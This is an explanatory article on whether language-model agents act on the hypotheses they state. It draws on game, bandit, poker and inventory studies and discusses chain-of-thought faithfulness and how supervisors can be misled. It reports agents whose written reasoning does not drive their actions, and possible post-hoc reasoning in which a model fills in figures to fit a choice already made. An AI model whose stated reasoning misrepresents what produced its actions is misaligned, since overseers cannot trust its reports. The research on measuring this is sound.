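# Whether AI agents act on the hypotheses they state

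## What it means for a stated hypothesis to drive an action

A language-model agent is a language model connected to something it can act on, such as a computer terminal, a web browser or a game. The model reads an observation, writes some text, and then issues an action, such as a command, a game move or a call to an outside tool. The environment returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The text before the action is the agent's reasoning, also called its chain of thought. It often contains a stated hypothesis, which is a guess about the task, for instance that a login fails because a file is missing. The agent's next action can match this hypothesis without being caused by it, so people who build and supervise agents may be wrong when they treat the hypothesis as the reason for the action, as they tend to do.

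### The agent loop

The common form of the loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which added a new kind of action, the "thought", to an agent's fixed list of possible actions. A thought is a piece of text that changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. The agent only adds it to the context, the running text that the model reads before it produces anything further. If c is the context and the agent writes a thought t, the new context is (c, t), and the model picks its next action based on that longer text.

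A stated hypothesis can influence an action only if the model writes it first, because language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and compute each token from the ones before it. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a connection from all earlier text to all later text, with a "causal mask" inside the model that blocks the opposite direction. A hypothesis written after an action was not part of the input to that action, however well it explains it, though it stays in the context and may affect the next one. Even a hypothesis written first may not influence the action, because the model's preference for that action may have settled before it wrote the hypothesis.

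Puzzle games like those in the benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) illustrate all this on a small scale. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The game executes the last action in the model's reply, and the whole reply carries over to the next turn. The benchmark has little use left as a test of ability, since ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. It is still a useful example because the designers know the true rules, and anyone with the game's source code can check a written hypothesis against them.

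Suppose a level shows the player's block in a corridor, with a red tile to its right, a blue tile to its left and a closed door farther away. The agent writes "the red tile opens the door" and moves right.

An agent needs more than a hypothesis to choose a move. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) treats a game mechanism as a conditional rule that changes certain parts of the board when some condition holds. For example, "If the player stands on the red tile, the door opens" yields a move only together with a goal (getting through the door) and a reading of the board (the red tile is on the right). *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates a belief about the current state, a preference over outcomes, and a decision mechanism that turns the two into an action. Below, a hypothesis "recommends"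 a move if that move would best serve the agent's goal were the hypothesis true.

In practice, observers do not always see the text that came before a move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions of the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard version carries forward visible notes that the model chose to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves reasoning from turn to turn in a form that outsiders cannot read. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the raw reasoning from a provider's summary of it and from the explanation a user finally gets. If the provider makes the summary afterwards, it was not an input to the move, even if it is accurate.

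### Agreement, causal dependence and completeness

Researchers call reasoning "faithful" when it reflects what produced the action. The term covers at least three properties. *Agreement* means that the action is the one the stated hypothesis recommends. *Causal dependence* means that the action would have been different if the stated hypothesis had been different. *Completeness* means that the reasoning mentions the factors that influenced the action.

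Papers use different terms. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) divides faithfulness into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Jia, Benton and Easley use sufficiency, completeness and necessity in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026). Necessity means the same as causal dependence, and sufficiency means that the text contains enough to determine the answer. They stress that their three properties are logically independent, and the game shows that agreement, dependence and completeness are too.

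An action can agree with a stated hypothesis without depending on it. Suppose the corridor on the right is wide and most levels so far have rewarded going right, so the agent would go right with any hypothesis or none. It writes the red-tile sentence and goes right, but it would still go right if "red" were replaced with "blue".

An agent's action can depend on its stated hypothesis without agreeing with it. For example, an agent that confuses the direction in which column numbers run might move left whenever it writes "red" and right whenever it writes "blue". Its move depends on what it wrote, but is always the wrong move for that hypothesis.

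Suppose now that the agent correctly moves right after writing "red" and left after writing "blue", but the prompt includes a stray line from an earlier session saying that a previous player liked the red tile. The agent chose red because of that line, but its reasoning never mentions it. Agreement and dependence hold, but completeness fails under the plain definition above. Jia and colleagues count reasoning as complete if the prompt adds little further information about the answer once the reasoning is known. The agent's reasoning passes that test if the line affects the move only through the written hypothesis, because the hypothesis alone then predicts the move. The plain definition is the relevant one for someone reading the transcript to find out what influenced the agent, because the reasoning omits the line even when it passes the other test.

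An account can also be complete without affecting the action. The agent might accurately describe everything that led it to go right (the wide corridor, the record of earlier levels and the position of the red tile) and still have gone right if it had written nothing.

Whether a hypothesis is true is a separate question from whether it drives an action, since an agent can act on a false hypothesis or be unaffected by a true one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of a game in 37 actions with a mistaken theory of what a click did.

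### Two paths from prompt to action

The cases above differ in the route by which information reaches the move. Jia and colleagues draw two:

```
prompt ─────► reasoning ─────► action
   │                              ▲
   └──────────────────────────────┘
              direct path
```

"Prompt" means everything the model has read before it starts the current stretch of reasoning, including the board and the history of play. The upper path runs through the written text, while the lower path bypasses it.

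Bao and colleagues list four structures that a model might follow on a given task. In a causal chain, the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning. In a common-cause structure, the prompt produces the reasoning and the answer separately, and neither affects the other. Full connection has both paths, and in isolation neither the reasoning nor the prompt affects the answer. The common-cause structure makes transcripts hard to interpret. In a board game, for example, an agent's stated hypothesis and its move can match on every turn because both come from the same board, even if the hypothesis has no effect on the move. Bao and colleagues call this "explaining" as opposed to "reasoning", meaning that the model produces text to suit an answer it already leans towards.

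*CASE* (2026), a paper on training models towards the chain structure, defines a process as faithful if the instruction influences the answer only through the reasoning. That seems too strict for agents. "The red tile opens the door" gives no coordinates, so the model has to look at the board again to find that the red tile is on the right, and this use of the direct path should be acceptable. It is fairer to require only that whatever decides between the red tile and the blue one pass through the text. *CASE* also points out a route from prompt to answer that the diagram does not show. The model computes its answer using internal states formed over the reasoning tokens while the prompt was in view, and those states can hold information from the prompt that is missing from the visible words.

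One can tell the paths apart by changing either the prompt or the sentence while holding the other fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper on general causal theory, notes that fixing the intermediate variables blocks every path except the direct one. In the game, this means deleting the stray tip from the prompt while keeping the red-tile sentence word for word. If the move changes, the tip was acting directly. To test the upper path, one changes the sentence and leaves the prompt alone.

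### Writing dependence as a difference

Call the red-tile sentence *h* and the sentence "the blue tile opens the door" *h′*. The causal dependence of an action on the hypothesis is then

P(action | do(*h*)) − P(action | do(*h′*)),

with the same board and history in both terms. The "do" means that somebody sets the hypothesis from outside. A researcher removes whatever the agent wrote, puts *h* in its place, lets the model choose a move, and repeats this often enough to estimate a probability. Then the researcher does the same with *h′*. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the formal version: to fix a variable externally is to delete all the arrows that lead into it in the causal diagram.

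Without the "do", P(action | *h*) is how often the agent takes the action when it happens to write *h*. Those occasions are not a random sample. Perhaps the agent writes about red tiles mainly when one sits in plain view at the end of a wide corridor, and it would go right on such a board even if it had not written *h*.

In a hypothetical example, one agent moves right with probability 0.90 after *h* and 0.15 after *h′*, a difference of 0.75. Another moves right with probability 0.90 after *h* and 0.88 after *h′*, a difference of 0.02. Anyone who watched only the turns with *h* in the text would see 90% agreement from both agents.

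The result depends on the choice of *h′*. A replacement that supports the same move will show no effect, even in an agent that follows its text exactly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* suggests replacing an assertion with its negation, on the grounds that the assertion is irrelevant if both lead to the same answer. In the game, "the red tile does not open the door" removes one reason for going right but doesn't favor another move, so the blue-tile sentence is a better test. Bao and colleagues instead compare the model's answers after an altered text with its answers after its own text. Jia and colleagues use masks and gradients to derive measurements from the two-path diagram.

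### Why agreement alone is weak evidence

Agreement is easy to measure because it requires only transcripts, but many actions are obvious enough that an agent would take them anyway. An agent's default move is the one it would make without any stated hypothesis. (Okcu and colleagues obtain something similar by forcing an action straight from the prompt, before any reasoning.) If the default move is also the one that follows from the hypothesis in 80 of 100 situations, an agent that always made its default move would agree with its hypotheses 80% of the time, even if they had no effect on what it did. A measured agreement of 85% would be only five points higher, so it would be very weak evidence that the hypotheses drive the agent's actions.

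An overall score of 85% doesn't show whether the agent acts on its hypothesis, because only the 20 situations where the default and the recommended move differ can test this. An agent that makes the recommended move in all 80 of the other situations but in only 5 of these 20 scores 85%. An agent that strays from the recommended move in 15 of the 80, perhaps to explore, but makes it in all 20 gets the same score.

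The remedy is to count only the situations where the two moves differ, or to subtract a baseline. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) subtracts a baseline. A predictor guesses the model's answer to a related question with and without seeing the reasoning, and the score is the gain in accuracy from seeing it. But even a high score on situations where the two moves differ doesn't rule out a common cause behind both the stated hypothesis and the action. Testing for that requires changing the stated hypothesis and checking whether the action changes too.

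A mismatch between an agent's stated hypothesis and its action can also mislead. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who keeps pushing an object in a game may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a wrong belief. An agent that writes "the red tile opens the door" and then steps on the blue tile may be ruling out the alternative. That is a sensible use of a hypothesis, but a naive tally would count it against the agent.

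### Changing the text and changing course

An agent also has to revise its hypotheses when evidence contradicts them. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, presents this as a main benefit of the loop, because an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can enter the next thought and redirect the run without outside help. This works only if the agent's behaviour changes along with its written hypothesis, which may not happen. If the agent reaches the red tile and finds the door still shut, four outcomes are possible.

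| | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent writes a revision** | It writes "red does nothing, so it must be blue" and heads for the blue tile | It writes the same sentence and steps on the red tile again |
| **The agent writes no revision** | It repeats the red-tile theory, or drops the subject, and heads for the blue tile | It repeats the theory and steps on the red tile again |

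The lower left cell is silent revision, in which the agent's behaviour responds to the evidence but its text never records a change of belief. This is the hardest case to establish, because an agent may reach the blue tile by chance. Liu and colleagues, who date when a player understands a rule, accept behaviour without a statement as evidence only if a purposeful prediction, test or plan leads to an outcome that rules out the remaining alternatives. They do not count ordinary movement or accidental success.

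The other cells also need careful interpretation. If the agent revises its hypothesis but does not change course, this suggests that the hypothesis does not drive its actions, unless the red tile is on the way to the next thing it wants to try. If the agent changes neither, it may be stubborn, or it may be acting reasonably if the tile could need two presses. If it changes both, the shut door may have caused each change separately.

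### Activations and probes

Researchers can also look for what an agent takes to be true in its activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from them. A researcher could record activations on thousands of boards, label each board by where the red tile is, and train the probe to recover the label on boards it has not seen. What a probe can decode about the task is called the agent's internal belief, but decoding it does not show that the agent uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that activations can contain information, such as leftovers from earlier processing, that later computation never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a related concern that a complex probe may infer features the network itself does not use. If the model has just written or reread "the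 red tile opens the door", a probe may also succeed simply because those words are in the input. To find out whether a decoded belief drives an action, researchers therefore have to change it and see whether the agent's move changes, just as they would with a written belief.

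## Single decisions with a computable right answer

Whether an agent acts on its reasoning is easiest to score when a program can compute the right move at every step. The scorer can then distinguish an agent that reasoned badly from one that reasoned well but did something else. One detailed study uses a gambling task known as a bandit, and another uses poker. In both, agents sometimes write down a correct calculation and then make a move that doesn't follow from it. The poker results suggest that, in these cases, the agent usually announces a move that already departs from its reasoning and then makes that move.

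### Where the term "knowing-doing gap" comes from

For language-model agents, the term goes back to *BALROG* (2024), a game benchmark by Paglieri and colleagues. The researchers gave models a short questionnaire about one of the games, NetHack, in which a player explores a dungeon. It included questions about whether eating rotten food has consequences (it can cause blindness, hallucination or instant death) and what happens when a player climbs the stairs on level 1 (the game ends at once). The models knew a good deal about NetHack, but when they played it, they often ate rotten food and left by those stairs. *LMAct* (2024), a benchmark for learning from long demonstrations, repeats *BALROG*'s observation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a model that can write out a correct method, even a full algorithm, but then fails to execute it. The paper suggests having an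 external interpreter run the algorithm instead.

The questionnaire is only indirect evidence about whether agents act on the hypotheses they state, because the model shows its knowledge in one conversation and acts in another. An agent that eats rotten food may have written nothing about the danger on that turn. In a closer test, the agent would write the correct belief just before acting. Okcu and colleagues describe three such cases in a grid world, where the model gpt-oss-20b correctly reports that a direction is blocked and then moves that way. They present these cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common the failure is.

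### The bandit task

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap. An agent in a room of coloured buttons has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives a noisy reward around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. At every step, the agent has to choose between a button that has given high rewards so far and one it knows less about.

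The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule makes this choice by giving each button *a* a score:

score(*a*) = average reward from *a* so far + α √(log *t* / *N*(*a*))

Here *t* is the number of the current step, *N*(*a*) is how many times the agent has pressed *a*, and α sets how much weight exploration gets. The added term is larger for buttons the agent has pressed less. For a button it has never pressed, *N*(*a*) is zero and the score is infinite, so an agent that always presses the button with the highest score tries every button once before repeating any.

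The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write down the UCB algorithm, compute each button's score, and then act on the scores. It did this for 50 steps in each of 64 bandits, for a total of 3,200 decisions.

To measure "knowing", the model was told to put its scores between markers, and the true scores were recomputed from the history. Its reasoning counted as correct if the same button had the highest score in both sets. Exact values were not required, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. To measure "doing", a press was classed as optimal if the button had the highest true score of all, greedy if it had the highest score among the buttons tried so far, and "other" if neither applied. A press that was both greedy and optimal counted as optimal.

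Because of that convention, a press can count as greedy only if some untried button has a higher score, so every greedy press in the data is a failure to try something new. The "knowing" part is also fairly easy in those situations, since writing infinity next to the untried buttons is presumably enough to pass.

### How often the agent ignored its own scores

These are the results for Gemma2 27B, as percentages of all decisions:

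| | Optimal press | Greedy press | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct reasoning** | 21.6 | 58.1 | 10.6 |
| **Incorrect reasoning** | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

Schmied and colleagues give two figures for the share of correct reasoning, 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix. Both figures appear in the April 2025 preprint and in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The top row of the table adds up to 90.3%, slightly more than either figure. These differences are too small to affect the argument.

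The paper also gives both 58% and 64% for the greedy presses, here because the two figures have different denominators. The agent reasoned correctly and then pressed greedily in 58% of all decisions. When its reasoning was correct, it pressed greedily 64% of the time (58.1 out of 90.3), which measures the gap between reasoning and action, and optimally only 24% of the time.

In one printed response, for example, the agent had pressed blue four times and green seven times, and had never pressed the other buttons. It wrote scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. The version of the formula it had written down gives about 1.58 and 1.62, so its arithmetic was poor but it ranked the two correctly. It gave the other buttons a score of infinity and noted that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green, even though the untried buttons' scores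 were infinite.

In this example, the agent's press matches the sentence just before it, "green has the highest score", but that sentence contradicts the infinite scores a few lines earlier. The knowing-doing figures do not separate this failure from cases where the agent names an untried button and then presses green anyway, so we can't tell from them how many of the greedy presses were like this one.

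Schmied and colleagues tested whether a badly worded prompt explained the results. They told the model to give priority to untried buttons and hinted that an infinite score always beats a finite one. The results stayed similar, but forcing the agent to try every button at the start improved its rewards a lot and brought Gemma2 27B almost level with the UCB algorithm, according to their preprint. So the model chose fairly well once it had seen each button's reward, and its main weakness was in giving up a known reward to try a new button.

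Greedy pressing also looks like the model's default, since the Gemma2 models tried only about 25% of the buttons in a ten-button room when they had to answer without reasoning. Gemma2 27B therefore seems to have mostly followed this default when it differed from the calculated move.

### What fine-tuning changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2 for 30,000 updates each. Each model wrote its reasoning and pressed a button, and the training made the text and presses that led to higher rewards more likely.

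The trained models explored more. In the ten-button room, the share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12% by the end of training, after an initial dip. Its regret, the reward it lost by not always pressing the best button, fell. According to the main text, regret was lower for the 9B model too, although the untrained 9B model did better in a scenario described in an appendix. Training also made the 2B model less likely to copy whichever button appeared most often in its history. With ten or fewer repetitions in the history, the share of copied presses fell from 70% to 35%. Adding a bonus reward of 1 for each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

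Schmied and colleagues' abstract describes this as "narrowing the knowing-doing gap", but their experiments do not measure that directly. They measured the gap only in the 27B model, because the smaller models struggled to compute the scores and put them between the markers. They trained only the smaller models, and published no table comparing what those models knew with what they did after training. The trained models may press new buttons because they now act on their calculations, or because the training gave them a different default. *When Greedy Wins*, a later study of bandit training, also treats how such training shapes exploration as an open question.

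### A later replication

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap with and without training. PaperGuide is a method for training agents that answer questions about scientific papers. The agent drafts a plan and then carries it out, and the training rewards both parts. As a side test, the researchers repeated the bandit experiment with three buttons, again in 64 environments of 50 steps.

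Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model given no additional training, reasoned correctly in 13.7% of decisions and made the optimal press in 41.6% of those. PaperGuide-7B, which was trained on a quite different task, reasoned correctly in 16.5% and made the optimal press in 50.3% of those. The gap between reasoning and action also exists in this other model family, and it was somewhat smaller after training.

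The numbers are hard to compare with those for Gemma2, though. Guessing which of three buttons had the highest score would be right about a third of the time, so a rate of 13.7% suggests that many responses contained no usable scores. Random pressing would also be optimal at least a third of the time, so 41.6% is weak evidence that the model was using its calculation. The improvement is based on roughly 440 decisions for one model and 530 for the other, and decisions in the same run are not independent, since an agent that avoids a button tends to keep avoiding it.

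All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models but did not test any frontier models.

### Splitting the gap in poker

The bandit figures compare a calculation with an action and leave out the step in between, where the agent states what it will do. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) scores that statement too, checking separately whether it follows from the agent's reasoning and whether the action matches it.

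The agents played Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator. In the main runs, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner (a model trained to reason at length before answering) each played 200 hands, with copies of the same model in all four seats.

The right answer depends on equity and pot odds. Equity is roughly the chance that the agent wins the hand. Pot odds are the cost of calling (matching the current bet) divided by the size of the pot after the call. A call breaks even when equity equals pot odds. If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. An agent with an equity of 0.42 then gains 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average by calling instead of folding.

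The simulator estimates equity from 500 random deals and derives a reference action. The agent should fold if its equity is below the pot odds, call if the two are within 0.05, and raise if equity is higher than that. Wang uses this rule as a fixed benchmark rather than presenting it as perfect play, which is intractable to compute for several players at this scale.

### How the parser created a gap

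A program has to find the agent's stated conclusion before it can check whether the action matches. Wang tried two methods. One program searched the agent's prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one it found. The other read an explicit tag, a line with the word DECISION and one of the legal moves, which the agent was prompted to write before issuing its action in a machine-readable format.

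| Model | Mismatch, free text | Responses parsed | Mismatch, explicit tag | Responses parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not usable | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The phrase search can misidentify an agent's conclusion because agents also discuss moves they don't intend to make. If an agent writes "I should raise, although against a tighter table it would be best to call", and then raises, the search picks out "call" and records a mismatch. The search also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses. DeepSeek-Reasoner puts its reasoning in a separate field, so the search found a conclusion in only three of its answers.

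The comparison is cleanest for Flash-Lite, because both of its rates appear to come from the same 441 decisions. The confidence interval for Haiku's 0.7% is so narrow that the figure must come from a much larger sample than its 26.4%, probably a separate run in which the agents showed more of their working. The drop is so large in both models that this difference in samples hardly matters.

A finding that a quarter of an agent's actions contradict its stated intentions can therefore depend on how the researchers extracted the intentions. Wang criticizes only this kind of phrase search, not experiments that manipulate the prompt or the reasoning. The criticism also does not apply to the bandit result, because Schmied and colleagues read the scores from between markers and the action from a fixed format.

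The mismatch with the tag is very low, but the agent only has to repeat a word to achieve this, since it writes "call" on one line and issues "call" shortly afterwards. The tag predicts the action almost perfectly, so it is useful to a supervisor who could step in between the two. But it may be little more than the action written twice, and the supervisor can't tell from it whether the reasoning above it had any influence.

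### From reasoning to conclusion

Wang had agents write their equity, their pot odds, the rule and their decision on four labelled lines before acting. Haiku played 150 hands this way and produced 1,928 complete responses, 62.1% of which matched the reference action.

In one logged decision, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. It restated the rule, which was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.217, so the rule required a raise, which was also the reference action. Haiku decided to call. It said that a call was profitable, which is true, but that a raise was not justified given the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents". The numbers are plausible and the action matches the decision, but the decision does not follow from the rule.

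Haiku's errors had three sources of similar size. Among the 653 errors with all four lines readable:

- 37.8% were input errors, with a stated equity more than 0.15 away from the simulator's estimate.
- 33.4% were misapplications of the rule, as in the example.
- 28.8% were borderline cases near a threshold.

The misapplications amount to 218 decisions, or 11.3% of all complete responses. Haiku may have broken the rule more often than that, because Wang looked for misapplications only among decisions that missed the reference action. The count would leave out any case where Haiku started from a bad estimate, broke the rule and reached the reference action by luck.

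These cases also may not show an agent acting against its own belief, because the prompt supplied the rule word for word and told Haiku to write it out. Haiku may have copied the rule without accepting it and then used its own judgment, which is not obviously bad poker when several opponents are still in the hand. Either way, a reader who took the written rule as the reason for the decision would be wrong.

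### Caution as the common direction

In 99.5% of the 218 misapplications, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking (passing without betting) or folding when the rule implied a raise. Most of these decisions were not close, since the stated equity averaged 0.19 above the threshold for raising. Wang argues that an agent that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions about equally. Wang's explanation is that hedging phrases such as "marginal strength" override the rule.

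Part of the asymmetry may come from the rule itself. When raising is correct under the rule, an agent can only err towards caution, because no bolder move is available. Raising is also correct very often, because when there is no bet to match, the pot odds are zero and any equity above 0.05 justifies a raise. If raising were correct in most decisions, most mistakes would be cautious even if the agent had no bias towards caution. The 99.5% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of decisions in which raising was correct.

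Wang tested the hedging account by adding an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand, and to raise above the threshold even with a weak-looking hand. Two seats at a Haiku table received this instruction and two did not. Haiku misapplied the rule in 13.9% of decisions without the instruction and 6.8% with it, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Lack of ability therefore can't explain all of the misapplications. Of those that remained with the instruction, 96.4% were still cautious.

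The test doesn't show that the hedging phrases themselves changed the decision. The new instruction banned caveats, but it also repeated the rule and stressed that the agent must follow it, and either part could have produced the improvement. In the logged example, the remark about marginal strength comes after the decision, so it cannot have been an input to it.

### DeepSeek-Reasoner

DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied the rule. Misapplications made up 3.1% of its complete responses, compared with 11.3% for Haiku. They made up 8.4% of its readable errors, compared with 33.4% for Haiku. The rest of DeepSeek-Reasoner's readable errors were input errors (51.5% of the total) and borderline cases (40.1%). Only 62% of its responses were complete enough to score, but Wang judges that the missing ones could not plausibly eliminate so large a difference.

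A model trained to reason may be better at following a rule to its conclusion. But DeepSeek-Reasoner writes the four lines in its answer, after reasoning in the separate field, so it may have chosen its move there and then filled in numbers to suit. About four-fifths of its larger errors in equity were underestimates, as one would expect if it had settled on a cautious move and written an equity to match. Poor estimation could produce the same pattern. The four lines would be consistent with each other in either case, so they don't reveal which explanation is right.

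Wang also gave agents the rule without asking for written working, which did not reliably help. Haiku matched the reference action 54.6% of the time with the rule in its prompt, against 61.0% when it reasoned step by step without the rule. Flash-Lite did worst with the rule, at 49.3%. Wang concludes that Haiku has difficulty applying a rule rather than knowing it. However, this version of the rule was to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds. It did not specify which of the two to choose, although agents were scored on that choice.

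### Why a match does not establish a cause

Mismatches in these studies show that the written calculation was not enough to determine the action. Matches are harder to interpret. Gemma2 27B reasoned correctly and made the optimal press in 21.6% of bandit decisions. Some of these were first presses of a new button, which are decent evidence that the calculation had an influence, since the agent gave up a familiar reward. Others may come from runs in which the agent had already tried every button. The best button tried so far is then optimal by definition, so an agent that ignored its scores and pressed whatever had given high rewards would often be counted as acting on them.

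Training can also produce the right actions without any text. Schmied and colleagues trained one version of Gemma2 2B to imitate a UCB player from the player's presses alone, and another from the presses together with the written calculations. Both ended up with about the same regret as the player. The second model's calculations and presses presumably match nearly every time, but the first model's result shows that the presses don't require written calculations.

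However, writing something before the press clearly changed Gemma2 27B's behaviour. With ten buttons, it tried about 65% of them when it reasoned first and about 25% when it did not. This comparison removes all of the reasoning at once, so it can't show whether any particular statement made the difference. The poker logs have the same limitation. To find out what Haiku's call depended on, someone would have to change the 0.42 to 0.10, or the word "call" on the decision line to "raise", and let the model continue from there.

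## Long tasks in which a correct diagnosis is followed by a poor response

In the bandit and poker studies, a program could work out the right move from what the agent saw. In a months-long task, the right move depends on conditions the agent has to infer and on consequences that arrive weeks later. An agent that does badly may have misread the situation, or read it correctly and responded poorly. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, built an inventory task to distinguish these two failures. The four models they tested usually named a hidden problem soon after it began, but two of them scored worse on average than a simple rule that ignores every warning sign. This is good evidence that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good response, but it doesn't show that the models ignore what they write.

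### The task

The agent manages ordering for an electronics importer over 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Customers want about 20 units a week. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks through the Suez Canal. Air freight costs $15 a unit, arrives the next week, and is limited to 20 units a week. Each unit of demand the agent can't meet costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

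Six hidden factors affect the business: demand, the supplier's health, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the canal. Each factor moves at random between normal and stressed conditions. The agent sees only symptoms, such as how many days ships wait for a berth, and some of these are misleading. For example, canal traffic falls just as sharply in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure.

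The agent must submit a written rationale with every weekly order, so each run contains 26 statements that researchers can compare with what was happening. Its orders never affect the hidden factors, so a random seed fixes all the shocks and readings in advance, and every agent can face the same 26 weeks. Deb and Krishnan selected 50 seeds: 12 with short, separate shocks, 15 with long port congestion that overlaps with a rise in demand ("persistent" stress), and 23 with three or more problems at once.

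### A reference policy that sees only what the agent sees

A high cost is hard to interpret without knowing what a good decision-maker would have spent. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *RetailBench* (2026), a 180-day supermarket simulation, the best model finished with a net worth of 24,351, while a rule-based reference policy reached 131,510. Some of that gap exists because the policy uses simulator data hidden from the agents, which can judge a supplier's quality only from returns and customer reviews.

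The reference policy in STOCKTAKE gets the same weekly readings as the agent. It interprets them with a Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for each possible hidden condition. Every week, the filter projects these probabilities forward using the rates at which conditions change, and then updates them on the new reading:

new P(condition) ∝ P(reading | condition) × projected P(condition)

When trouble is building at the canal in the simulator, it turns into a real closure with probability 0.5 in a given week and into a false alarm with probability 0.2. Both produce the same fall in traffic, so after that fall the filter's probability of a real closure is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. The next week's traffic shows which one occurred.

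The factors change independently of each other and of the agent's orders, so the policy can track six small sets of probabilities separately, which makes an exact filter practical. The policy then samples about 200 possible futures, tests a short list of orders and protective measures against them, and picks the cheapest option.

The comparison still isn't quite equal, because the filter uses the simulator's true rates and the agent gets only a description in words. An agent may fall short because it doesn't know how long port congestion tends to last, or because it draws worse inferences than the filter from the same readings. Deb and Krishnan attribute the shortfall to how agents act on their beliefs rather than how they form them. To establish that, they need to grade the rationales as well as equalize access to information.

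### Scoring costs and beliefs

The skill score places an agent's cost on a scale between the costs of two other policies. The "floor" policy orders enough each week to bring the units in stock and in transit up to about 93, whatever the symptoms. The reference is the Bayes-filter policy, whose cost is averaged over 20 runs.

skill = (floor cost − agent cost) / (floor cost − reference cost)

On seed 1, the floor cost $9,101, the reference policy cost $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means that the agent spent more than the floor, and a score above 1 means that it spent less than the reference policy. Scores above 1 occurred in 33 of the 196 scored runs, since the reference policy is good but not perfect.

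A small language model measures the agent's beliefs by reading each rationale and listing the factors the agent describes as current problems. *Detection lag* is the number of weeks between the start of a stressed period and the first rationale that names the stressed factor. The *knowing-doing rate* is the share of correctly diagnosed stressed weeks in which the agent ran short of stock, so a higher rate is worse.

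The grader seems reliable enough to measure the knowing-doing rate, which depends only on which truly stressed factors the agent named. A second model agreed with the grader on those factors 89% of the time, although the two gave exactly the same list for only 43% of 100 sampled weeks. The checks covered an early batch of twenty seeds, not the later runs.

| Model | Stressed periods detected | Mean lag (weeks) | Mean skill | Stockouts, diagnosed weeks, persistent seeds | Stockouts, all diagnosed weeks | Stockouts, undiagnosed stress weeks |
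|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 37% | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 43% | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 34% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 40% | 26% | 11% |

The models detected problems about equally often but differed widely in cost. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the difference doesn't come from their ability to read the situation. That goes a little too far, because an agent gets credit for naming a factor even if it misjudges how severe the problem is or how long it will last. The metrics also don't count false alarms. The two models with the lowest skill named problems fastest, and they may have paid for protection against problems that didn't exist.

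Each model played each seed only once, so individual scores are noisy. The differences in average skill between models are probably too large to be chance, but scores varied a lot from seed to seed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median score was 0.15, and it spent less than the floor on 28 of the 50 seeds.

### Why diagnosed weeks still end in stockouts

On the persistent seeds, 34 to 43% of correctly diagnosed stress weeks ended in a stockout. There are two reasons not to read this as the share of weeks in which the agent knew about a problem and failed to act.

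With all four models, stockouts were roughly twice as common in the stress weeks that the agent diagnosed as in those it missed. One explanation is severity, since severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to empty the shelves. Diagnosis itself presumably doesn't cause shortages.

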